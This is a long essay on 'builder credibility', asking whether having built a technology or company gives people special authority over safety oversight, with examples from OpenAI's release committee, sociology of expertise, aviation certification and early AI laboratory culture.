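# Builder credibility and the legitimacy of safety oversight in technology firms

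## What it means to claim authority from having built things

Builder credibility is the standing that people gain in an argument about a technology because they built it, or built the company that sells it. People without such a record can lose standing because they lack it. This matters most inside technology firms, where overseers, who may be individuals or groups, have the job of checking, delaying or forbidding what engineers and managers want to do. One example is a four-person panel at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that can halt the release of a new system. According to Fortune (2025), the panel's remit ranges from models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots whose poor design harms their users' mental health.

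When an overseer says stop, the people who wanted to go ahead often answer that the overseer has never built anything. This can be a remark about the overseer's career or a broader complaint about competence, as when OpenAI's employees wrote to their directors in November 2023 that the board was not competent to oversee the company. The objection contains at least three arguments, and each needs different evidence.

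The knowledge claim is that building a technology teaches things about its dangers that nobody can learn in another way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, made this case in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview given when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". This is a strong point, because an overseer who can list failures, but cannot tell which are likely or how hard they would be to prevent, will worry about the wrong ones. Engineers also never write down much of what they know, such as which test results the team quietly distrusts or which fix broke something else last time. Effective accelerationists, an online movement for faster technological progress, go further and hold that people learn about a new technology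 only by going ahead with it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement.

LeCun's example shows engineers learning by building, but TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. An overseer mostly has to decide whether an engine is safe enough yet to carry passengers, and it is not obvious that skill in designing engines is enough to judge that. Builders can also know a product well without understanding the industry that will use it. The New Atlantis describes a "graveyard" of software startups whose founders went into other industries with little idea of how those industries worked.

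The stakes claim is that only people who bear the consequences of a decision should make it. The claim concerns incentives, so it still applies even if the overseer knows as much as the builders do. An official may lose a career for letting a dangerous product through but usually suffers nothing for blocking a good one, since the people it would have helped never find out. A founder whose product never ships loses money and years. We should therefore expect people with no stake in a product's success to block products too often. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the people who bear the consequences are the builders. Much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on users and on people who never chose to use it, so the stakes claim, read literally, would give the decision to them.

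The membership claim is that only people whom the group recognises as "one of us" may judge its work. People seldom say this aloud, so it is easy to underrate. Doctors and lawyers largely discipline their own, and there are reasons for such an arrangement. Engineers will tell a colleague things they would keep from an inspector, so an overseer they accept may be better informed without being more skilled. A request to wait is also harder to dismiss as timidity when it comes from somebody who has shipped products. But a group that hears only from its own members is badly placed to notice what they have all come to overlook. Drawing such a line around the experts is also a way to win or keep authority, a practice sociologists call boundary work.

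### What the builders have written

The fullest statement of the builders' position is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen. He co-wrote an early web browser, co-founded the browser company Netscape and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has gone on for six decades under varying names, including "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "existential risk", "risk management" and "sustainability". He adds that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Still, many internet firms use "trust and safety" as the name of the department that deals with abuse and dangerous content, so people who work there would find their own job on his list.

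A little later, Andreessen opposes "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he calls unelected, unaccountable and guilty of "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences". This is almost purely the stakes claim. He argues it heatedly because he believes any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the preventable deaths "a form of murder". He never writes that critics have built nothing.

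One of Andreessen's own figures is hard to reconcile with his argument. To show how much innovation benefits others, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. If that is right, the rest of society also has most of the stake in whether a product is delayed and, if harms spread in a similar way, in whether it is safe.

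Andreessen bases the knowledge claim on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the scattered information on which people in a market act. In Andreessen's version, "all actual information is on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. This is a serious argument against a planning ministry, but a much weaker defence of a firm about to release an AI model, because a few people at the centre of that firm decide for everybody. Prices also carry information about what buyers want, but very little about harm to people who are not buying.

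Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) answered that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics and that he served on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. This suggests he is inconsistent more than it refutes him, since a person can sit on a company's board and think one of its departments is a mistake.

In September 2025, McCune (2025) put the same view in a more practical form in *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay for Andreessen's firm. He asked governments to "appoint builders to decision-making roles" and complained of regulators with "zero firsthand experience". He wants every regulator of new technology to include people who have helped to build companies, but does not ask for everyone else to be removed. He compares this to tax law, which he says nobody gets to write without having filed a tax return. But filing a return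 gives people experience of living under the rules, not expertise in tax. That experience is a good reason to hear from founders about regulation, and an equally good reason to hear from the users of AI products about safety.

By 2026 the criticism seemed to have shifted to people who ran AI companies themselves. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that he wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape AI policy (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). He also said that people who predict catastrophe "spend too much time theorizing", in remarks that The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* read as a jab at other heads of AI companies. Huang could not credibly say that these executives had never built anything, so he criticised them for theorising instead. In September 2026 David Sacks, a company founder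 and an adviser to President Trump, also took the builders' side, arguing in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that safety was the developers' job and that public worry was turning into "a panic".

By then, though, many developers were worried too. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the industry leaders calling for a general slowdown that same month, while Huang, the US president and Chinese authorities dismissed the fears. Martindale also found that developers of the leading Western models favoured a slowdown and supporters of openly downloadable models were much less keen, which suggests that business position divided the two camps at least as much as experience did. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,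 and by 2023 he was already arguing with both of them over whether AI threatens humanity. When builders of that rank disagree, people cannot use the fact that they have built things to decide which of them to believe.

### Making technology, running companies, sitting on boards

"Builder" also covers more than one kind of experience. People who make a technology learn how it fails and what the tests miss. People who run a company learn how a month's delay affects payroll, customers and the next round of funding. People who sit on boards learn how to get straight answers from managers who have reasons to filter them, when to hire their own lawyers, and how to remove a chief executive without wrecking the firm. Few people have all three kinds of experience, and two sides can argue for a long time before anybody notices that they mean different things by "builder".

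LeCun's quarrel with Alexandr Wang shows that founding a valuable company need not earn a person any authority among researchers. Wang co-founded Scale AI, which labels data for training AI. In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in the company and hired Wang to lead its AI work, which briefly made him LeCun's superior. By McCune's standard, Wang is a first-rate builder. LeCun said Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", and added, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." In *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, Ngo (2026) relayed these remarks from a Financial Times interview. LeCun was partly making the knowledge claim, but his last remark is about membership and rank. Wang was his boss and not an overseer, so the episode does not show how LeCun would have taken a safety ruling.

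### The overseers and what they may do

An overseer's formal power is whatever law, charter or contract allows it to do, even if others think it uses that power unwisely. Boards of directors have the most formal power. Many American technology companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has the board manage the company or direct those who do, unless the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, though some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Delaware requires a director to be a natural person but does not require that person to have built anything.

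Internal ethics and safety teams have the least security. Their members are employees who review products and write recommendations, and if they can block a launch, it is usually because an executive gave them that right and can take it back. An executive who dislikes their advice can ignore it or disband the team. Outside advisory panels are more independent but often have even less power. The firm picks their members, decides what to show them, and can disregard their opinions unless a charter makes those opinions binding.

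Release committees, which decide whether a product may launch, vary widely, and the role of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has changed more than once. At first it could only make recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. In September 2024 Altman left and the committee gained the authority to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. The same reshuffle therefore gave the committee more power and removed its best-known company builder. A year later Delaware News (2025) set out stronger terms. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than the company, its chair may not sit on the company's board, and it can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The nonprofit alone also appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

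### Legitimacy and its rivals

Experience in building things does not guarantee that anyone will accept a person's decisions. Legitimacy is the belief, among the people a decision affects, that the decider had the right to make it. Legitimacy is separate from formal power. Engineers may obey a committee that halts a release and still think it had no business interfering, while a senior engineer with no official role in safety may have enough legitimacy to talk a team into waiting. Both the committee and the engineer may be wrong about the danger. A record of building things may also count for a lot with engineers but little with regulators or the public.

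It is hard to show that an overseer made the right decision, which probably explains much of the appeal of builder credibility. If an overseer stops a product, nobody sees what the product would have done. People who cannot check the decision judge the overseer instead, whose career is easy to look up.

When an overseer loses, there are two possible explanations besides a lack of credibility. The first is power: overseers lose because their opponents control money, labour or jobs. Investors can withhold funds, staff can leave together, and an executive can end a contract. If this explanation is right, an overseer with a brilliant engineering record would also lose, and one with no coding experience would win if nobody could reverse the decision. The second is process: overseers lose because they prepared or explained the decision badly or chose the wrong moment, and could have won with more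 care. If credibility is the explanation, the decision would have stood if a respected builder had made it with the same powers and in the same manner.

Real cases seldom offer such a clean comparison. The explanations also overlap. A threat by staff to resign is a form of power, but how many sign may depend on their opinion of the overseer, which may depend on how well the overseer explained the decision. When the winners say afterwards that the overseer had never built anything, this is much stronger evidence that they found the claim useful than that the overseer's lack of building experience was why they won.

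Five questions help to pull the explanations apart in a particular case:

1. Who decided?
2. What had they built, and was it technology, a company or neither?
3. What formal power did they hold?
4. How did they explain the decision, and to whom?
5. Who could reverse it?

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's release committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, so critics could not easily claim that he does not understand the technology. A later appointee, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI before working on AI standards for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation stressed his government work when it announced his appointment. The committee has both technical standing and formal power, so the delays don't reveal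 which of the two made them possible. Kolter's testimony explained the delays to a court, not to the engineers who had to wait. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, which could presumably overrule it or change its members.

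## Theories of expertise and of who may judge

Zico Kolter does his research at a university, not on the models his committee can hold back. Whether he can judge them depends on how much of an expert's knowledge someone can learn without doing the expert's work. Sociologists of science have studied this question since the 1970s, often by spending years among physicists.

### What builders know and cannot write down

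The best support for the knowledge claim comes from work on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named it, used the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and nobody learns to ride by studying it. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them got one working from published articles alone, and those who succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

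The laser builders learned from other people what written accounts left out. If knowledge of a technology's dangers is passed on in the same way, an overseer who works from written reports will miss a good part of it. But this leaves open whether somebody could learn as much from the same contact without ever building a laser.

### Learning to judge without learning to build

Collins came to think that, for many purposes, someone who cannot do the work of a field can still judge it. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do the work, without being able to do it.

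Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a specialist language can exist only if some group does what the language is about, but that an individual can then learn the language, and with it an understanding of the practice, through conversation. That person still cannot build the apparatus, but in their view the understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Much of science already relies on this, since peer reviewers assess experiments that they could not have performed. The strongest version of the theory is that no test confined to language could tell a fully fluent outsider from a practitioner. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

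They test it with the imitation game, the parlour game from which Alan Turing developed his test for machines. A judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. In one experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. Collins (2016) reports in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time among blind people. Something similar may happen in a firm, where ethics staff hear engineers talk all day but engineers seldom hear ethicists.

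The best-known pretender is Collins himself, who spent about a decade among physicists looking for gravitational waves. One physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Of nine other physicists who read the answers, seven could not tell which were Collins's and two picked him as the physicist. The result is impressive, but the rules helped him because the organisers banned mathematical questions and removed obvious signs of style. Few overseers will have had ten years to prepare.

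In 2015 Collins played again with more people, eight new questions and a maximum score of 32. Specialists in gravitational waves marked the answers, giving three of their colleagues an average of 27 and Collins 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' own department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. The groups were too small for the exact gaps to mean much, but a career in a neighbouring branch of physics seems to have helped much less than years of talking to the specialists. This weakens the case for treating "builder" as a general qualification, because building a web browser or a payments company is further from building a language model than those astronomers' work was from gravitational waves.

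Collins and Evans allow for what they call referred expertise. A manager who has done scientific work in one field knows what such work involves, and can use that experience to lead specialists in another. This is a point in favour of overseers who were once engineers. Their experience helps them understand the problems engineers face, but does not enable them to judge whether a particular test result is sound.

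Interactional expertise also fades. By 2015 Collins was attending about one physics meeting a year. He was sure that physicists had got a question about underground detectors wrong, until he found that they had changed their minds over the previous decade without his noticing. He minded more that he no longer knew whom to take seriously. The emails he saved from the first two days of a major discovery were written by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. An overseer who reads every document but doesn't know which engineers exaggerate has a similar problem.

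An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, shows what a non-builder with this kind of expertise can do. LIGO was designed to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the "power-recycled" configuration that the large instruments would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he regarded this as hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a gap between the test and the full-size instruments, and finding such gaps is a large part of a safety overseer's job. His case drew on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so a good question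 from an outsider was not a sufficient reason to stop the project.

The theory is open to objections as a guide to oversight. *Constructing Expertise* (Rip 2003) criticised Collins and Evans for starting from the core-set, the small group of specialists directly involved in a scientific dispute. The sociologist Brian Wynne complained in the same year that they took for granted what the dispute was about. Wynne's complaint matters a great deal inside firms. If engineers have defined the question as whether a model passes their tests, an overseer fluent in their language may answer it very well and never ask whether the tests are any good. Fluency also comes from long and friendly contact. Collins writes of the physicists that "I got to like them and like their project". Such attachment would be worrying in an inspector, even though it is admirable in a sociologist.

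### Who sees the uncertainty

The knowledge claim treats builders as one group, but *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of how Americans designed and argued over nuclear missile guidance, gives a reason to distinguish among them. MacKenzie proposed that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people at a middle distance from it. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had real doubts, because they knew how much they had inferred from a limited number of test flights. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had the fewest doubts. People who disliked the programme or preferred a rival technology, such as bombers, had the most. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty at the middle distance the certainty trough.

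Collins and Evans describe something similar in pure science, where specialists often keep doubting a result after other scientists have accepted it. The other scientists learn about the work from summaries, which leave out most of the argument. People who have to act on a result also have little use for small uncertainties, since they must either fund the project or not.

The engineers who run a firm's safety tests are therefore likely to see more uncertainty than its founders, product managers and investors, who are committed to the product and rely on other people's results. A founder may have written the first version of the system, perhaps years ago, but what matters here is whether the founder still sees the raw results. The knowledge claim is thus a reason to listen to working engineers, and gives much less support to a chief executive who says the product is fine because they built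 the company.

MacKenzie's curve is a sketch, not measured data, and it shows how sure people are, not how often they are right. An overseer who distrusts the whole industry may have many doubts but poor reasons for them. The chief executives who called for a general slowdown of AI in September 2026 do not fit the curve well, since they are as committed to the technology as anyone. They may be closer to the research than most managers, or they may have had commercial reasons to want their rivals to slow down too.

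### Judging the engineers instead of the engineering

Some overseers accept that they cannot do the technical checking themselves. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, studied how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation, approves new airliners. For example, the FAA requires that an engine survive sucking in birds, so testers fire birds into a running engine from a cannon. The birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, but specialists disagree about where that is and how fast the birds should be flying. Pilots argued that the standard speed of 200 knots was too slow. The FAA replied that a faster bird could put less stress on the blade. Settling such questions takes judgement from people who know the engine intimately, and a modern airliner raises thousands of similar questions.

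The FAA delegates most of its certification work to the manufacturers. It appoints some of their engineers, typically with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf while the manufacturers keep paying them. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of these engineers grew by 330% and the FAA's certification staff by 31%, so the ratio of appointed engineers to FAA staff rose from about three to one to eleven to one. When Boeing built its 747-400, FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of the test plans. In Downer's account, the FAA cannot answer the technical question of whether an aircraft is safe, so it answers the social question of whom to trust instead. An engineer told him that the best way to separate competent people from good talkers was to ask their peers.

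This is the best case for builder credibility as part of oversight. The FAA needs experienced builders because its own staff know less, but it keeps the legal authority to refuse approval. The obvious weakness is that the people who do the checking are employed by the firm that wants approval. Downer was writing before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and leading to much criticism of how far the FAA had relied on Boeing's staff.

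It is also doubtful that AI firms could copy the system. Downer has argued elsewhere that conditions peculiar to aviation let engineers know how reliable an airliner is, and that they cannot justify the same confidence about nuclear reactors. Airliner designs change slowly and fly millions of hours, so regulators eventually find out whether they trusted the right engineers. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, and no service record covers the most serious failures people worry about.

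### Drawing the line around the experts

Treating expertise as something that groups claim, as well as something they have, helps explain why people bring up an overseer's career when they do. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the idea of boundary work to describe how scientists present science to the public. He argued that they pick whichever features of science contrast best with a particular rival.

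His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few jobs and little public money. The Church was one of their rivals. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to direct such prayers at one hospital and compare its death rate before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal helped Tyndall present science as empirical and useful in contrast to religion.

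Engineers were harder rivals for Tyndall because their work was plainly useful. Self-taught mechanics had built the steam engines and railways, and many people in Britain thought they had done so without help from science. Tyndall also competed with engineers for official influence. He advised the government on lighthouses from 1866, but resigned in protest in 1882 after a dispute over lamps in which officials preferred the advice of practical men. Against the engineers, he argued that science was theoretical and pursued truth for its own sake, while mechanics worked by trial and error and could not explain their own successes. He therefore placed science above mere practice when he argued with engineers, although he presented it as practical when he argued with bishops. He was not necessarily lying, since science is both practical and theoretical, but he chose which side to mention according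 to his audience.

The claim that only builders may judge has also changed depending on whom it was used against, as it did when Jensen Huang faced pessimists who ran AI companies. Gieryn (1998) examined many more such disputes in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* and found no stable criteria that separate science from everything else. Engineers in AI laboratories have long drawn boundaries of their own, and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe watched them decide what counted as real work. Overseers also draw boundaries when they present themselves as the only people at the firm without a conflict of interest. But a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true, as Tyndall's claim about typhoid was.

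In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do a certain kind of work. A profession wins it by getting others to accept its description of the problem. Describing the risk from a new model as a matter of failure rates gives the work to engineers, while describing it as a matter of who may impose a danger on whom gives ethicists and lawyers a better claim. Abbott described several ways such contests can end. In an advisory settlement, which fits most ethics teams quite closely, one profession keeps control of the work and another has the right to comment on it. Abbott thought these settlements unstable, because the advisers may be gaining control of the work or losing their place in it.

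### When outsiders know something

Boundary work alone does not explain why it can matter a great deal which outsiders a group shuts out. The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, are an example. In 1986 rain brought radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster down on the hills where their flocks grazed. The government restricted the sale of sheep, at first for three weeks, because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. It did not, and on some farms the restrictions lasted for many years. Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew a great deal about the matter that the scientists did not. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce contamination in the sheep grazing there. The farmers said that hill sheep lose condition when penned and that the results would be useless. The scientists later abandoned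 the trial.

Collins and Evans think the farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, who had spent decades working with hill sheep near a nuclear plant. In their view, the case does not show that ordinary people know as much as scientists. The farmers lacked the scientists' language, so they had no way of making the scientists listen. AIDS activists in San Francisco had similar trouble influencing the design of drug trials until they learned to talk about trials as the researchers did.

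Collins and Evans add a thought experiment that separates the knowledge claim from the stakes claim. Suppose a group of London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and so have the right to a say in what happened to them, but they would still know nothing about sheep. Founders and investors often have both kinds of claim, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Users of a product usually have a stake without technical knowledge, which entitles them to a say in how much risk is acceptable but not in how to run the tests.

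The public can also be badly wrong about a test. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the damage worse if left in place. Viewers could not have been expected to notice this. The organisers had more technical experience than anyone, but it took outside specialists to point out what the test lacked.

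### Choosing between experts

A company director with no technical training may have to choose between engineers who call a model safe and a safety team that disagrees. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an essay in the philosophy of knowledge, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in such a position:

1. the arguments that each side gives, including how well it answers the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each side;
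3. what independent experts think of the two sides' competence, which includes formal credentials;
4. each side's interests and biases;
5. each side's track record.

A career spent building things is real evidence of expertise under two of Goldman's headings, appraisal by other experts and track record. Under a third, interests and biases, it counts against the builder, because a person who built the product usually wants to see it released. Agreement among experts, another of his headings, is easy to misuse. Goldman pointed out that extra believers add nothing if they simply follow a leader, so forty engineers who sign a letter on the strength of one test have given the director only one piece of evidence.

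Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best guide. A novice who cannot follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. A record of five successful product launches does not show how well someone judges safety. For that, a director needs to know how often the person's forecasts of failure came true, and how often a product failed after the person had called it safe. Few people have such a record, but firms could start to build one by having engineers and overseers write down their predictions before each release.

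The arguments themselves are a poor guide for a complete outsider. In Collins's second imitation game, two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field also marked the answers. They gave the specialists an average of 19, Collins 20, the other physicists 17 and their fellow social scientists 19, so everybody sounded about equally expert to them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that weighing the rival experts can reliably bring a novice to a better justified judgement either. That seems too pessimistic for a firm, where a director can question both sides for weeks and bring in somebody independent, but it is a reasonable concern about a board that has to decide over a weekend.

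### Trespassing in both directions

Engineers often accuse ethicists of straying into matters they do not understand. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) named this fault and gave a test for it. He defines expertise as having enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. An expert in one field trespasses by passing judgement in another without that expertise. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then campaigned for huge doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment.

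Many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized." Whether to release an AI model is one of them, because it depends on the engineering question of how the model behaves and the ethical question of what risks a company may impose on people who have not agreed to them. An ethicist who says that the model will fail is trespassing, and so is an engineer who says that the remaining risk is acceptable.

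Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as an engineer implies by calling ethics mere opinion. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, as when an ethicist calls a product so plainly wrong that no test result could count in its favour. The third, probably the most common among successful people, is that their skills carry over. Ballantyne checks this last claim against psychological research. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light got better at hitting an underwater target after experimenters changed its depth, so skills do carry over between very similar tasks, but the evidence that they carry over between distant ones is much weaker. People also sometimes apply a skill where they should not. When researchers told pupils that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on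 board and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. An engineer who answers a question about consent with a benchmark score makes a similar mistake.

Critics think Ballantyne is too strict. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decided which fields belong to whom, and objects that he ignores the good that trespassers can do. This is Gieryn's point in another form, and it has force in a field as young as AI safety, where nobody has a long-established claim to authority. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers often have relevant skills and evidence, but also need to judge well when to defer and to whom. Bowles, in *Technological trespassers*, applied the label to technologists.

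Ballantyne recommends that people who trespass on another field work with someone trained in it. An ethicist has far more right to be confident in an argument if an engineering colleague has checked its technical half, and the same goes for an engineer with a colleague in ethics. He also thinks people may investigate questions outside their field, as long as they do not hold confident opinions about the answers. This helps overseers, because to ask for another month of tests they have to believe that the evidence is incomplete, which takes less expertise than believing that the model is dangerous.

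### Whether anyone is an expert in ethics

All of this assumes that ethics is a field of expertise that outsiders can trespass on. Some philosophers have doubted it. C. D. Broad wrote in 1952 that it was no part of a moral philosopher's job to tell people what they ought to do. Peter Singer replied in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts better than most people and can think about moral problems full time. He argued that it would be surprising if none of this made them better at reaching sound conclusions.

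Later research counts against Singer's side. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people sets of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should not affect a sound judge, but it swayed the philosophers at least as much as the others. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) found that professors of ethics behaved no better than other professors on most of the measures they used, such as answering students' emails. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a doctor who smokes may still be right about smoking. David Archard (2011) made the more basic objection that moral philosophers test their theories against common-sense moral beliefs, so they cannot claim to know better than the people who hold those beliefs. Ethics also lacks events like eclipses, which everyone can observe and which show who was right.

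A firm's ethics staff need to know who is likely to get hurt, what happened when other firms tried something similar, what users think they have agreed to and which excuses have failed before. People can learn these things, and others can check them, so this is ordinary expertise with its own evidence and skills. It rarely requires knowing the ultimate truth about morality. Sceptics about moral expertise may well be right that nobody is an expert on how much risk is ultimately acceptable. In that case, a record of building things does not make builders experts on it either, and the decision belongs to whoever has the right to speak for the people at risk.

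### What the theories predict

Goldman and Ballantyne, and in part Collins and Evans, wrote about whom people should believe. Their ideas yield predictions about firms only if we assume that people there recognise good judgement, which they may not. Under that assumption, the theories give different predictions about when an overseer's decision will stand.

- On Collins and Evans's theory, what counts is recent and regular contact with the team. An overseer who has never written code but has spent years among the engineers should do about as well as one who has, and better than a famous engineer from another field.
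- If MacKenzie is right, working engineers will share more of an overseer's doubts than managers will. Decisions should last longer when the overseer can put the engineers' own doubts in front of the executives.
- Downer's account suggests that decisions stand when trusted engineers have done the checking and somebody outside the firm keeps the power to refuse.
- Abbott would expect an overseer with a recognised jurisdiction to prevail more often than one who only advises, whatever either of them has built.
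- Goldman's list favours overseers who have been right before in ways that others could see, and who gain nothing from saying no.
- On Ballantyne's view, decisions that ethicists and engineers reach together should hold up better than decisions that either group reaches alone.
- Gieryn's theory concerns the objection more than the decision. People should mention an overseer's lack of building experience mainly when they dislike the ruling, and should find some other fault if the overseer turns out to be a builder.

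Abbott's prediction is hard to tell apart from the power explanation. The process explanation has separate support from research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair.

Gieryn's prediction is probably the easiest to check against real cases. Most overseers approve far more than they block, and their careers are the same whichever they do. If colleagues had doubted an overseer's competence all along, there should be some trace of it from before the first refusal. Doubts that appear only afterwards were more likely caused by the refusal than by the overseer's career.

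## How AI laboratories have treated critics who did not build

Two disputes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) come close to testing Gieryn's prediction that people will find some other fault in a critic who turns out to be a builder. In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had never built an AI program, argued that the field was stuck. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the field's best-known programs, argued that it was heading somewhere it should not go. Leading AI researchers attacked both men. The researchers' replies are easier to understand if one knows what people in these laboratories counted as work.

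### What counted as work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among researchers who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, from knowledge the researchers gathered by interviewing the specialist. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that the researchers reserved the word "work" for "building systems". They did not count writing grant applications, sitting in meetings or interviewing the specialists, although no system could have existed without these tasks. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, borrows the phrase "building systems" to explain the low status of ethics tasks today.

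This habit left out people as well as tasks. The researchers did not count secretaries and administrators, who were mostly women, as members of "the lab". Forsythe thought the habit also damaged the programs. Expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", giving sensible answers within a narrow subject and useless ones just outside it. Forsythe argued that their builders, who saw this as a purely technical problem, had partly caused it by overlooking the same kinds of things in the specialists' work as in their own.

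At least one builder reached a similar view on his own. In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, Blackwell (2025) recalls his years as an AI engineer, when he designed an expert system for handling emergencies on the London Underground. He decided that the main obstacle to his firm's AI products was its poor understanding of users and customers, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

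Forsythe's parents were both computer scientists, which helped her get access and may have sharpened her opinions. AcaWiki's summary of her collected papers, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, describes her as "an unabashedly critical scholar" in her exchange with James Fleck, who had published a response to her work. Fieldwork like hers is good evidence of how people talk when nobody is asking them to justify themselves. It cannot show how many laboratories had people who talked this way, or whether those laboratories built worse programs than the rest. Expert systems also failed because nobody could write enough rules by hand.

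### "Once you have gotten your own system working"

Philip Agre met the same norm as a doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, before he became a social scientist. In a memoir of the period, Agre (1997) wrote that the field organised its methods, language and values around working systems. The "result" of a project was a working system, and an "idea" was a way of building one. Researchers told the field's history mainly as a sequence of systems and secondarily as a series of debates.

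Outside critics, however scholarly, could expect AI researchers to tell them that they had missed a basic point. Anyone who disliked the researchers' definitions of reasoning or planning could propose others, but was told that "once you have gotten your own system working we will listen". Agre often encountered an explicit rule against criticising other people's work, under which the only proper argument was that one's own system did better on some problem.

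Agre had some sympathy with this. Good writing cannot make a failed method work, and researchers felt that this gave them a discipline philosophers lacked. Agre also thought that building things was an important way to learn about the world, but he objected to making it the only way to earn a hearing.

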